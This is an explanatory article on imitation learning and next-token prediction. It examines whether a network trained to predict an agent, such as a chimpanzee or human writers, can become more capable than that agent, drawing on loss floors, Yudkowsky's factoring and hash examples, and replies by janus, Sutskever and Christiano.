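# Imitation learning and the capabilities of the imitated agent

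## What is being compared: the agent, the training task and the trained system

A neural network trained to predict what a chimpanzee will do next might turn out less capable than the chimpanzee, about as capable, or more capable. The question of which to expect matters most when the agent is a person, because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, start out as networks that learn to predict human writing. Well-informed people disagree about the answer, partly over facts, but a good part of the disagreement comes from confusing three things: the animal or person that produced the data, the task of predicting that data, and the network that training produces.

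### Imitation learning and next-token prediction

Imitation learning means training a system to produce the outputs that an agent produced in the same situations. The imitated agent can be a human, an animal or another computer program, and is customarily called the "expert" whether or not it is skilled. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the aim as approximating the expert's policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. The training data usually pair each situation the expert faced with the action it chose.

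The simplest version, behavioural cloning, dates from the late 1980s, when a driving system called ALVINN mapped visual input straight to control commands. During training, the network receives a situation and outputs an action. The training program compares that action with what the expert did, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its action in the same situation would be closer to the expert's. According to the textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the method assumes that the expert acts optimally. The procedure doesn't check this assumption, so if the driver habitually cuts a corner, the network is trained to cut it too.

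Cloning can also go wrong for a reason unrelated to the expert's faults. If a cloned driver drifts slightly towards the kerb, it encounters a view of the road that is not in any careful driver's log, responds badly, and drifts further. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis count this build-up of small errors among the method's main problems, and it is one reason a clone can do worse than the agent it copies.

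Next-token prediction applies the same method to text. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In a single forward pass (one run through the network's layers), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. Companies train their chatbots further, partly by reinforcement learning, which uses a score for results instead of an agent's recorded outputs. The dispute about imitation is over what capabilities a model can gain from the prediction stage alone.

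A program turns the network's probabilities into behaviour by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back into the network, and repeats. In the chimpanzee's case, a robot would turn left or right according to the draw, and the view after the turn would become the next input. The pseudonymous writer janus uses the word "simulator" for predictive models, because repeated sampling yields whole runs of behaviour that follow the learned probabilities. A reader quotes janus in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), an essay about OpenAI's GPT language models by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. The same network serves as predictor and actor, but during training it always continues from something the agent really did, while in use it continues from its own earlier outputs.

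### Cross-entropy loss and its floor

Training a language model lowers its cross-entropy loss, which is the average surprise, in bits, of the agent's actual outputs under the model. If the model assigned probability q to an output, the surprise is −log₂ q. The surprise is 0 bits for an output the model assigned a probability of 100%, 1 bit for 50%, and 2 bits for 25%.

Take a chimpanzee that goes left at a fork 75% of the time, with nothing visible beforehand to show which choice is coming. A predictor that puts left at 75% pays 0.415 bits when the animal goes left and 2 bits when it goes right, so on average it pays 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.811 bits a choice. Every other setting costs more:

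| Probability given to "left" | Average loss, bits per choice | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.811 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.189 |
| 95% | 1.136 | 0.325 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Always predicting left would give the most correct predictions. But assigning left a probability of 1 makes the loss infinite when the animal turns right, which it eventually does.

The log records each of the chimpanzee's choices (left, left, right, left) but not its 75% probability of going left. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call such records "hard labels", as opposed to "soft labels", which would give the probabilities themselves. The network can still learn the 75% probability from many hard labels, because predicting it minimizes the average surprise. Sampling from the network then gives a robot that goes left on three turns in four. If the food is always on the left, the robot finds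 it as often as the chimpanzee does, unless someone lowers the sampling temperature, which makes the model choose its most probable outputs more often.

The 0.811 bits are the irreducible loss, the part that no predictor with the same information could remove. Whatever a model pays above that is its own error. In general:

cross-entropy loss = H(Y | X) + average of KL(p ‖ q)

Here Y is the agent's next output, X is the information the predictor has, p stands for the true probabilities and q for the model's. H(Y | X), the conditional entropy, measures the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits a predictor needs if it uses q when p is true. It equals the sum of p × log₂(p/q) over all possible outputs, and it is zero only when q matches p exactly. For the 50/50 guesser it is 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.189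 bits, the gap in the table.

The split is standard and is the first equation in Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. According to *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), the entropy term depends only on the task, so a larger model or more data does not change it. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) finds that even an omniscient learner could not reach zero loss.

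The irreducible loss depends on what the predictor can see. Suppose the chimpanzee goes left exactly when its keeper stands on the left, which happens on 75% of mornings. A predictor that can see the keeper can reduce its loss to zero, while one that can't see the keeper cannot get below 0.811. The second predictor is still calibrated, because when it gives left a 75% probability, the chimpanzee goes left 75% of the time. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the equivalent for text, a model that always reports how common each token is overall and is perfectly calibrated even though it ignores the context. A language model sees the preceding text, and *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how the loss changes with each extra token of that text.

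The floor, H(Y | X), does not reflect how much computation it takes to work out Y from X. If X determines Y, H(Y | X) is zero even when the calculation would take centuries, so all of the model's loss counts as its own error. Much of the later argument depends on this.

### Difficulty, loss and capability

A commenter on Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* described a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Perfect play requires breaking the cipher, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. The commenter argued that if a network trained on this game wins 33% of the time, the difficulty of the task is not very interesting.

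In the example, the encrypted move determines the real one, so the irreducible loss is zero bits. Against an opponent who chooses at random, a network that cannot decrypt has a loss of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits per move, the same as if it guessed without seeing the encrypted move. The task is therefore extremely hard, but the network's loss is no better than chance and it has gained no skill. Discussion of how "hard" the training is tends to conflate these facts.

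Task difficulty is best defined as the knowledge and computation needed to reach a stated loss. Comparisons of difficulty mean little without that loss, and a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suggested always naming a task together with a performance threshold. Predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to function as a typical human is easier than predicting the next word on the internet almost perfectly. The ranking can reverse at different thresholds. Another commenter thought that matching GPT-4's actual loss at GPT-4's task was probably much easier than matching a human's performance at the human task.

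The loss that a real model reaches can be measured, but the floor has to be estimated because nobody knows the true probabilities behind human writing. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fitted the floor as a separate constant for each kind of data. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured 77 publicly available model checkpoints (saved versions) on web text from August 2026 and used a floor equivalent to about 0.46 bits per byte, within a range of roughly 0.38 to 0.48. In their fits, the excess over the floor shrinks as a power of model size. Their exponents imply that a tenfold increase in parameters removes about 36% of the excess in the Pythia model family and about 51% in the Delphi family. Each further tenfold increase removes the same share of what is left. On those curves, models get closer to perfect prediction as they grow but never reach it, and the size of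 the remaining gap is uncertain because the floor is an estimate.

Capability gained is what the trained system can do for a user on tasks other than lowering its loss, so it has to be measured separately from the loss. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assign a reward to every possible output in every situation and compare the trained model's average reward with that of the people it learned from. The loss includes no such reward and weights all text equally, which no user does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a sentence about Nairobi. A human reader cares which country the city is the capital of, but guessing that "capital" follows "the" counts just as much towards the loss. Better guesses of either kind can lower the average loss, so a drop in the average does not show which kind improved.

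Knowing the training task also doesn't tell us how the network performs it. Scott Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person working through a sum is thinking about the sum. He cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents positions in the line along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotation. Nobody could have inferred that mechanism from the instruction to predict the next token. Calling a system "only" a predictor therefore doesn't establish how it makes its predictions or what else it can do.

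### The ceiling claim and the difficulty claim

The ceiling claim is that a system trained to imitate an agent cannot become more capable than that agent. Every training target is something the agent did, and the loss is at its minimum when the network's probabilities equal the agent's. On this argument, a network that reaches the minimum is a perfect copy of the agent, and a perfect copy cannot be better than the original. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said that on the surface, learning to predict people "means that you can only copy people", and then disputed that inference. In July 2026, the AGI Friday newsletter article *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* still described the claim as a common argument that needed refuting.

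People who claim that imitation limits a system's capabilities do not always mean the same limit. A language model imitates a vast number of authors, so the limit might be the typical author, the best one, or everything they collectively know. AGI Friday means the smartest author. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, are closer to treating collective knowledge as the limit. They argue that new theorems and technologies lie outside the existing data, and that a system that had learned to reason from the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. They qualify the claim, writing that imitation "in isolation" "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis make a still weaker claim, that the imitator is not in general *intended* to find better solutions than the expert,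 though it may well be faster or handle larger problems than a slow expert program could.

The opposing claim, the difficulty claim, is that a system trained on a task harder than being the agent will therefore become more capable than the agent. It comes from Yudkowsky's essay, where he calls it "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs are trained on a harder task than being a person. A person making up a sentence can say anything, but the predictor has to work out what that particular person will say. Training favours every improvement in prediction, including those that require abilities the speaker lacks. The inference is that training therefore makes the network more capable than the speaker.

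Yudkowsky did not take that last step. He wrote that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways, and in the later discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* he endorsed the narrower reading that the prediction objective does not top out at human ability. A commenter who agreed with him wrote that training of this kind "could produce wildly superhuman systems", whereas the difficulty claim requires that it will.

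Where predicting an agent is harder than being it, the ceiling claim and the difficulty claim cannot both be true, though both can be false. A network might be capable in principle of outdoing the chimpanzee and still fail to, because training ends with its loss far above the floor or because the knowledge that reduced its loss is useless for anything else. A single system that learned only by imitation and beats the agent it imitated is enough to refute the ceiling claim, but establishing the difficulty claim also requires evidence that the system became better *because* its task was harder than being the agent.

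## Arguments that predicting an agent can demand more than being that agent

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, reworked from Twitter posts in April 2023, responds to the ceiling claim. One commenter had heard this claim from skilled engineers at Google, who thought that even enormous networks would stop at human level because the internet is human-level. Yudkowsky responds with examples of text that is easier to write than to predict. The reason differs between examples, and some support stronger conclusions than others.

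### The factoring example

Yudkowsky supposes there is an online list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. To write the entry "3233, 53, 61", the writer picked 53 and 61 and multiplied them, which is easy to do by hand. The network reads from left to right, so it has to predict 53 after seeing 3233 but before seeing either prime.

To do that reliably, it has to factor 3233. If the list always puts the smaller prime first, the missing number is a prime no larger than the square root of 3233, which is about 56.9. Trying the sixteen such primes in ascending order means ruling out fifteen before reaching 53, which divides evenly. Once 53 appears in the text, finding 61 takes a single division.

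The network's loss on "53" depends on how much of this work it can do. Suppose it spreads its probability evenly over the primes it can't rule out:

| What the network can do | Primes still possible | Loss on "53", bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the answer is a prime below 56.9 | 16 | 4.00 |
| Also rules out 2, 3 and 5 by looking at the digits | 13 | 3.70 |
| Tests every prime up to 31 | 5 | 2.32 |
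| Factors completely | 1 | 0 |

A writer who can multiply but not factor would stay near the top of this table if asked to predict someone else's list. The loss can still fall from there, but it reaches zero only for a predictor that can factor, which the writer never had to do. The irreducible loss on "53" is zero because 3233 has only one factorisation.

The gap between multiplying two primes and recovering them from their product widens as the primes get larger. The writer's computer can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, using about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, but no publicly known method would recover those primes in any practical time. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT obviously won't succeed with primes of significant size.

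Reversing the entry to read "53, 61, 3233" makes the task far easier without changing the irreducible loss. The network can't determine in advance which primes the writer will pick, but once they are on the page it only has to multiply them, whereas in the original order it has to factor the product. If the writer draws at random from 1,024 possible pairs, the draw contains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of chance, so no predictor can average a loss below 10 bits per entry in either order. An ideal predictor incurs this loss on the product in the original order and on the primes in the reversed order.

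A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that writers often give an outcome before the events that led to it, so a predictor has to infer the events from the outcome, which is harder than the reverse. As an extreme case, the commenter described text that lists a logic circuit's outputs before its inputs. A perfect predictor of such text could find inputs that produce any achievable output, which is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The commenter thought that GPT-9 would almost certainly not manage this, but attributed that to the limits of buildable networks and training methods, not to the loss function.

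### Hashes, and the difference between plausible and correct

Yudkowsky's next example is a hash followed by the text that produced it. A hash function turns any text into a short string of apparently random characters. Computing a hash is quick, but cryptographers design the function so that nobody can recover the text from its hash. The person who publishes the pair writes the text first, computes the hash, and puts the hash before the text. A predictor reading the hash would have to break the function to work out the text that follows.

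Yudkowsky uses this example to contrast prediction with another way of training a network to imitate. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could pass this test by the writer's own method, since it can choose the hash and any matching pair would do. Next-token training instead scores the network against a particular pair that somebody has already written, so the network doesn't choose the hash. Another commenter noted that a GAN that has to continue a given text faces an even harder task than the predictor.

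The hash example can also make a trained network look less capable than the people it imitates. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* imagined a network that can compute hashes but not break them. Such a network could in principle choose a phrase internally, output its hash, and then output the phrase, producing valid pairs as any person with the right software can. But training discourages this strategy. The chosen phrase would almost never match the one in the training text, so assigning high probability to its hash would produce a high loss. The network gets a lower loss, 6 bits per character, by giving each of the 64 possible characters a probability of 1/64. Sampling from this network therefore produces a meaningless string followed by an unrelated sentence.

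Another participant replied that the network might learn the forward computation from cases where the hidden text is easy to guess, such as a common password, and then apply it more widely. The first commenter answered that this works only when the text is easy enough to guess. On either view, a network can be worse than the people who wrote its training text at producing that kind of text, because training scored it on a different problem.

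### Text that reports the world, or leaves out the working

Researchers write the results section of a scientific paper after running the experiment and seeing what happened, whereas a predictor has to work out the result from the preceding text. News reports also record what happened, and Yudkowsky suggests that some describe events that perhaps no human could have foreseen.

*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* develops this with an example it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors who don't understand a new disease write down case histories. In one, a patient who farms bats arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctors only have to record the fever, but a network has to predict it. The network can start from the fact that coughs and fevers often appear together in text, but to become more accurate it eventually needs something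 like a theory of the disease. That theory, which none of the doctors had, might also indicate which medicine would help.

In the doctors' case, the history rarely determines what happens to the patient next, whereas in the factoring case, "3233, 53, 61", the first number determines the other two. Some of the loss on case histories is therefore irreducible, however much medicine the predictor knows. The rest can be reduced by learning regularities across many patients. A network that has read thousands of histories is better placed to find these than a doctor who has seen three, so its advantage here comes partly from having more evidence.

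Other passages are hard to predict because their authors spent a long time on them. Yudkowsky's example is a rap battle that someone spends an hour writing. If it runs to 300 words, the writer averaged 12 seconds a word, whereas GPT-4 gets one forward pass per token, which he puts at 200 steps "or however many layers it's got". Several readers objected that people also rap without preparation, which is true, but revision creates a difficulty that improvised verse doesn't have. A writer who has settled on a punchline can go back and set it up with a word in the first line. To predict that word, the predictor has to foresee a punchline that the writer already had, much as it has to find primes that the list's author already knew.

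Much of this difficulty would disappear if the text included the writer's intermediate steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) proves that for any function a computer can evaluate efficiently, there is a dataset from which even a very simple next-token predictor can learn to approximate it. This predictor is linear, meaning that its next-token probabilities come from a linear function of the preceding text. The theorem depends on the dataset spelling out the intermediate steps. In the factoring case, an entry might read "3233: not 2, not 3, not 5" and continue to "53 works, leaving 61", so that each step requires at most one division. But the theorem only shows that a suitable dataset exists, and people mostly publish their conclusions without their scratch work. Sutskever described a similar pattern in his 2023 interview with Patel, saying he thought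 the models of the time were bad at multi-step reasoning when they had to answer directly and quite good at it when they could write out their reasoning.

### Predicting a particular speaker

Yudkowsky argues that a network trained on text containing human mistakes isn't necessarily as error-prone as the people who wrote it. He compares the network to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors and reproduce them when playing that person. Her performance is as error-prone as the person she plays, but she may be less error-prone herself.

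Suppose one pupil always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and so writes 52 − 17 = 45, while another subtracts correctly and writes 35. A network that predicts both pupils' answers must be able to follow both procedures and infer from earlier answers which pupil's worksheet it has been given. Writing 45 on the first pupil's worksheet is therefore not evidence that the network can't subtract.

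However, if the training data contained only the first pupil's work, the network would not need to subtract correctly. As one critic of the essay observed, the most efficient way to predict a consistent mistake is often to run the faulty procedure that causes it. No one can predict truly random slips. The actress example therefore shows that a more capable system can produce flawed output, but it gives no reason to expect such a system behind the flawed output.

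In Yudkowsky's last example, which he calls perhaps the simplest, someone asks you to make up random words and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading your entire social media history, and gives a 20% probability to "mongo" coming next. You only had to say the word, but the predictor had to work out who was speaking in enough detail to anticipate a nonsense word. Yudkowsky compares this to predicting how a flint handaxe will chip, since someone who does that well is not mostly a thing that behaves like flint, with a little extra machinery for deciding which piece of flint to be.

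If a predictor gives the spoken word a probability of 20%, its loss is 2.3 bits. A listener who thought a million invented words equally likely would have a loss of about 20 bits. Nobody knows how much of that difference any predictor could remove, because the speaker's history may not determine which nonsense word they say. "Mongo" is therefore the weakest of the examples, since it lacks the guarantee arithmetic gives for 3233 that the answer can be found, although it illustrates the gap between speaking and predicting most vividly. Yudkowsky wrote that GPTs were not yet at this level.

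### What the examples establish

The factoring example shows what is wrong with the argument that a perfect copy of the agent can't be better than the original. Sampling from a perfect predictor would indeed produce lists just like the writer's. But the writer and the network get there by solving different problems:

- The writer starts with the primes and computes the product.
- The network starts with the product and has to compute the primes.

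If a user types in their own product, of a size that appears in the list, a perfect predictor will give its factors, which the list's author might not have been able to find. A system trained only to imitate, and trained to its minimum loss, would therefore be better at factoring than the agent it imitates. So the ceiling claim is false as a claim about what imitation allows in principle.

This refutation applies only when the predictor sees something different from what the agent knew. The commenter who raised the order of text accepted that a predictor won't do better than a process if it sees each stage and only has to predict the next one from it. For example, a network might be trained to predict which path a chimpanzee takes at a fork. If the network receives everything that affects the choice, including the chimpanzee's memory of where it last found figs, it only has to learn how the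 chimpanzee chooses. If the network has only a camera's view, it has to infer that memory from the animal's behaviour, which the chimpanzee never needs to do. Human text is usually closer to the second case, because it leaves out most of what its author knew.

The training objective can reward abilities beyond the agent's own. The training loss is an average over all the text, so if a predictor with only the agent's abilities has more than the minimum achievable loss on even one passage, a more able predictor can get a lower average. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that at human-level ability, the loss still falls as ability increases. Another critic accepted this conclusion while rejecting other steps in Yudkowsky's reasoning, including his comparison with "being an actual human".

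The examples show that a network would lower its loss by surpassing human ability. They do not show that any actual network does so, that training can find the improvement, or that a network of a given size could carry it out.

### Where janus and Sutskever place the limit

Readers repeatedly bring up janus's essay *Simulators* (September 2022) in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which Yudkowsky published seven months later. In *Simulators*, janus proposes that the upper bound on what a dataset can teach is "not the most capable trajectory, but the conditional structure of the universe" that the trajectories jointly imply. A trajectory here is one recorded run of behaviour, and conditional structure means the facts about what tends to follow from what. In the new disease example, a thousand histories together may establish that bat farmers with this cough go on to develop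 a fever, even though no single history does. janus added that extracting such knowledge might not be trivial.

Sutskever made a similar claim about what a network must learn. Yudkowsky credits him with a short version of it, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow. Sutskever discussed the idea with Jensen Huang, the founder of NVIDIA, on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that a network has to learn "some representation of the process that produced the text" to compress the statistical correlations in text really well, even though it might seem to learn only the correlations. He called the text a projection of the world. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) shows that he was describing the first stage of training, before OpenAI communicates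 what it wants to the network.

In both statements, the world the text describes sets the limit, rather than the people who wrote it, but the two need different kinds of support. The claim by janus is about what the data contain, and examples like the case histories largely establish it. Sutskever's claim is about what trained networks learn, and checking it requires testing them or examining their internals. A network can lower its loss for a long time by learning correlations that reveal little about the process behind them, such as the association between "cough" and "fever".

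In the interview with Patel later that month, Sutskever went further. Asked how next-token prediction could surpass human performance, he suggested asking a sufficiently smart network what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Even if no such person exists, he thought the network could probably extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He expected this to work to "a pretty decent degree", though not indefinitely.

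This argument is more speculative than the factoring example. When a network guesses the factors of 3233, the training text contains the right answer, so the loss falls if the guess improves. No training text contains the words of a person wiser than everyone who ever wrote, so training never scores the network's guess about what that person would say. The quality of that guess depends on how well the network generalises beyond its data, which can't be inferred from the training objective.

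### The objection that real networks will never predict that well

Several readers thought the argument was beside the point. They granted that a perfect predictor of all text would have extraordinary abilities, but saw no reason to think that existing kinds of network could come close to perfection with a realistic size and amount of training text. A critic in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argued that we can infer very little about what a system will do from what the loss function "would like", just as we can't infer much about human abilities from the difficulty of predicting winning lottery numbers, which some people try to do. On the "mongo" example, the same critic thought that any mind with limited resources would hardly try to model strings of random words, because doing so would be such a poor use of those resources.

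*The Limit of Language Models* agrees with janus about the upper bound but concedes that models may not reach it in practice. It says that the diversity and comprehensiveness of the training data will limit what a model can attain in deployment. In *Simulators*, janus had already named two ways in which prediction might stop short of general intelligence. Some of the necessary predictions might be too difficult for even a much larger network to learn, or the text might not contain enough information to improve them.

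Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he was disputing the ceiling claim and never said that GPTs would become perfect predictors. In their view, one counterexample refutes the ceiling claim, even if no real network will ever factor a 600-digit number. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* draws the same modest conclusion, that there is "no clear ceiling" on how smart such models could get.

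The reply succeeds logically, but it means that the examples don't support a forecast. They show that human authorship of the text is no reason to expect networks to stop at human level, but they give no reason to expect networks to go further.

The factoring and hash tasks both reward abilities beyond the writer's, but only the factoring task gives training a gradual path to them. This difference suggests why the answer could vary from one ability to another. Gradient descent, the usual method for making the small adjustments of training, needs small gains in skill to bring small reductions in loss. The factoring table has such intermediate steps: ruling out 2, 3 and 5 reduces the loss by 0.3 bits, and testing every prime up to 31 reduces it by another 1.4. A well-designed hash has almost no such steps, because a network that has worked out half of the function predicts the hidden text no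 better than one that has worked out none of it.

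## Why a difficult prediction task need not give a useful system

Even if training finds every improvement that the loss rewards, the resulting network might be of little use. This is easier to see when the network is trained to imitate an animal rather than a human author, because few people want a machine that behaves like an animal.

### A perfect predictor of a chimpanzee

Imagine that cameras film a chimpanzee for years while a network learns to predict where each of its limbs will be a tenth of a second later. No human can do this. A good keeper may sense that the animal is about to lose its temper, but can't predict the exact position of its limbs when it does. To predict well, the network has to keep track of the animal's mood, hunger and habits, what the other chimpanzees are doing, and how far a branch bends under its weight. Suppose the network eventually reaches the lowest achievable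 prediction error, so that its probabilities are the true ones given only what the film shows.

An engineer then connects the network to a robot with a chimpanzee's body and lets it act by sampling from the network's predictions. The robot climbs, scratches itself and steals food from its neighbours. Building it would be an impressive feat of engineering, but it behaves like a chimpanzee, so it can't read a map or wire a plug. Mastering a prediction task that is beyond any human therefore doesn't always make a system more capable than a human.

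Much of the network's predictive skill may be of no use to the robot. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out that a simulated coin only has to come up heads half the time, whereas predicting an actual flip is much harder. The same goes for the chimpanzee that turns left at a fork 75% of the time, which leaves the first network with an irreducible loss of 0.811 bits. If a second network were given a scan of the animal's brain and could read the coming turn from it, which no living person can do, its loss would fall to zero. But the robot has no brain to scan, and without a scan the second network can only turn left 75% of the time, as the first does.

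### What a user could get out of the network

The network would have learned more than the robot's behaviour shows. Some of this knowledge concerns only one animal, such as its dislike of a particular keeper, and some concerns chimpanzees in general, which a zoo might pay for. The film also records events the animal did not choose, such as a fall when a rotten branch snaps. The network has a lower loss if it gave the fall a high probability beforehand, which requires some knowledge of rotten wood that the chimpanzee evidently lacked. The network also has to infer from a glance or a pause what the animal remembers, and that ability to reason from slight evidence might or might not work on other subjects.

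A user can recover some of what the network has learned by reading its probabilities instead of sampling from them. If the user shows it a chimpanzee reaching for a branch, the probability it assigns to the chimpanzee falling is a forecast of whether the branch will hold. That forecast may be better than the chimpanzee's judgement, but the robot still copies the judgement and puts its weight on the branch. The method works only for questions that a chimpanzee's movements can answer. To ask about a steel bridge, the user would have to show the network a chimpanzee walking onto one, and training never tested the network's probabilities in that situation.

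The order in which the log records events can also affect whether the robot uses what the network has learned. Suppose figs are on the left on 80% of mornings and on the right otherwise, but the chimpanzee has never noticed and picks a side at random. If each morning's record opens with a note of whether the animal found figs, the user can write "found figs" at the top and let the robot run. On the mornings when the chimpanzee succeeded, it had gone left 80% of the time, so the robot now goes left 80% of the time too. It finds figs on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of mornings, compared with the chimpanzee's 50%. If the note came at the end of the record instead, the network would still learn where the figs usually are, because that helps it predict the note, but the robot would choose a side at random.

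A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* proposed using the same trick for chess by training a good enough predictor on game records that name the winner before the moves, then asking it for a game that White wins. In both cases the user gets more than the imitated agent could do, but only because the data happen to include a label that the user can use to request success.

A perfect predictor can also produce a robot that does worse than the animal. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) examines systems that take whatever action a model predicts a capable agent would take, and concludes that they are usually less capable than the agents they predict. One cause is what the paper calls an auto-suggestive delusion, in which the system acts as if it had seen something it never saw.

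Suppose the figs are now equally likely to be on either side, but the chimpanzee saw them the evening before and always turns toward them. The cameras missed the figs, so at the fork the network can only give each side 50%. Once the chimpanzee has turned left, the figs must be on the left, and the network correctly predicts a confident climb up the nearest tree. When the network drives the robot, the turn is a random draw, but the network still treats it as evidence of where the figs are. The robot therefore climbs an empty tree with the same confidence about half the time, whereas the chimpanzee finds the figs every morning, even though the network predicts the chimpanzee as well as the film allows.

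A related problem arises when a network is trained on several agents, because each action is evidence about which agent is acting. Suppose a skilled chimpanzee picks a good nut-cracking stone 90% of the time and a novice 50%, and the film shows both equally often. At first, the network assigns a 70% probability to a good stone. If the robot's first draw is a bad stone, the probability that it is imitating the novice rises to 83%, and the chance of a good stone on the next draw falls to 57%. One bad draw therefore makes the network less likely to imitate the skilled animal, even though it has learned exactly how often that animal picks a good stone.

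*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* reports that further training on the model's own output addresses these failures. In the fig example, the network would train on many turns it had generated itself, and could learn from them that its own turns give no information about the fruit. The experiments establish that the mechanism is real, but they used simple models and artificial data with clear rewards, so they can't show how often it harms a large language model.

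### Why human text is different

People already pay for explanations, computer programs and legal advice written by humans. A network that imitates a competent programmer is useful for the same reason the programmer is, even if its prediction error is well above the lowest achievable. A network that falls equally far short in predicting a chimpanzee would only behave like a clumsy chimpanzee. Predicting the chimpanzee's limb movements may well be as hard as predicting the programmer's next token, so difficulty can't explain why the network that imitates the programmer is so much more valuable.

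Text also makes it much easier to ask a predictor for things. People have written about fig trees, steel bridges and most other subjects a user might care about, and they often write a question followed by its answer. A user can therefore type a question and sample the text that follows. The chimpanzee's predictor gives the user no comparable way to ask, even if it has learned a lot about wood.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) finds no reason to expect a model that merely copies the people in its data to exceed their abilities. A model that predicts what people would write under stated conditions might do better, since the conditions can imply more capable people than any in the data. For example, a user might supply the masthead of a medical journal dated 2060. But the paper holds that predicting humans still can't elicit abilities beyond those of any conceivable human. The equivalent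 limit for the ape's predictor is any conceivable chimpanzee, so it would not help a user who wants a medical journal.

The limit is looser than it sounds, because people can write down answers they couldn't have worked out, as whoever wrote the list of factored numbers did. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, considers a more ambitious case, a prompt announcing a thoroughly checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. It suggests that a future model could conceivably continue with a valid proof even if no human in the training data could have found one. This is possible, but it depends on what kind of proof usually follows such an announcement. The proofs announced so far have been wrong, so an excellent predictor might reasonably continue with another wrong one. A contributor to the same discussion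 expected at least some limits on how much intelligence anyone could get from a model trained only to predict text.

Sampling can also hide how unsure the network is. Suppose it gives a 60% probability that a drug trial succeeded and 40% that it failed. If a user asks for the results section of the paper, the sampled text will report one outcome as flatly as a real paper would, without showing these probabilities. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that papers ChatGPT wrote in 2023 looked scientific but reported experiments that never happened and cited references that led nowhere. Another noted that no amount of intelligence would let GPT-4 supply a new experimental result unless existing knowledge already implied it.

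### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded to Yudkowsky's comparison between GPT's training task and being a human. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a human. But he did not think the comparison was fully meaningful, because a model can keep improving at prediction almost indefinitely and GPT-4 was far from the upper limit.

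He also compared training to evolution. If humans are the product of a training process too, their score is genetic fitness, and nearly perfect fitness is probably harder to reach than nearly perfect prediction. Anyone who ranks systems by the difficulty of their training task would then have to place humans above GPTs, along with every other species that natural selection has shaped, including bacteria.

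A reader asked why difficulty should matter less for a model far from the limit. Christiano answered with the example of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's move is shown encrypted with RSA. He thought that if a trained player wins only a third of its games, as it would by guessing, its task is intuitively easier than proving Fermat's last theorem.

What a network learns from this game depends on whether the encryption includes randomness. If "rock" always turns into the same long number, the network will soon learn which of three numbers means rock and will win every game without any knowledge of cryptography. Practical RSA systems prevent this by mixing random padding into each message, so that "rock" looks different every time and the network, with nothing to memorise, can only guess. A loose description of the task ("see the move under RSA and beat it") fits both versions, but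 the network doesn't learn to break a cipher in either.

Language models predict text far better than chance, so they have learned a great deal. Christiano's reply is consistent with this, because it shifts the focus from the best possible score to the score a model actually reaches and how it reaches it.

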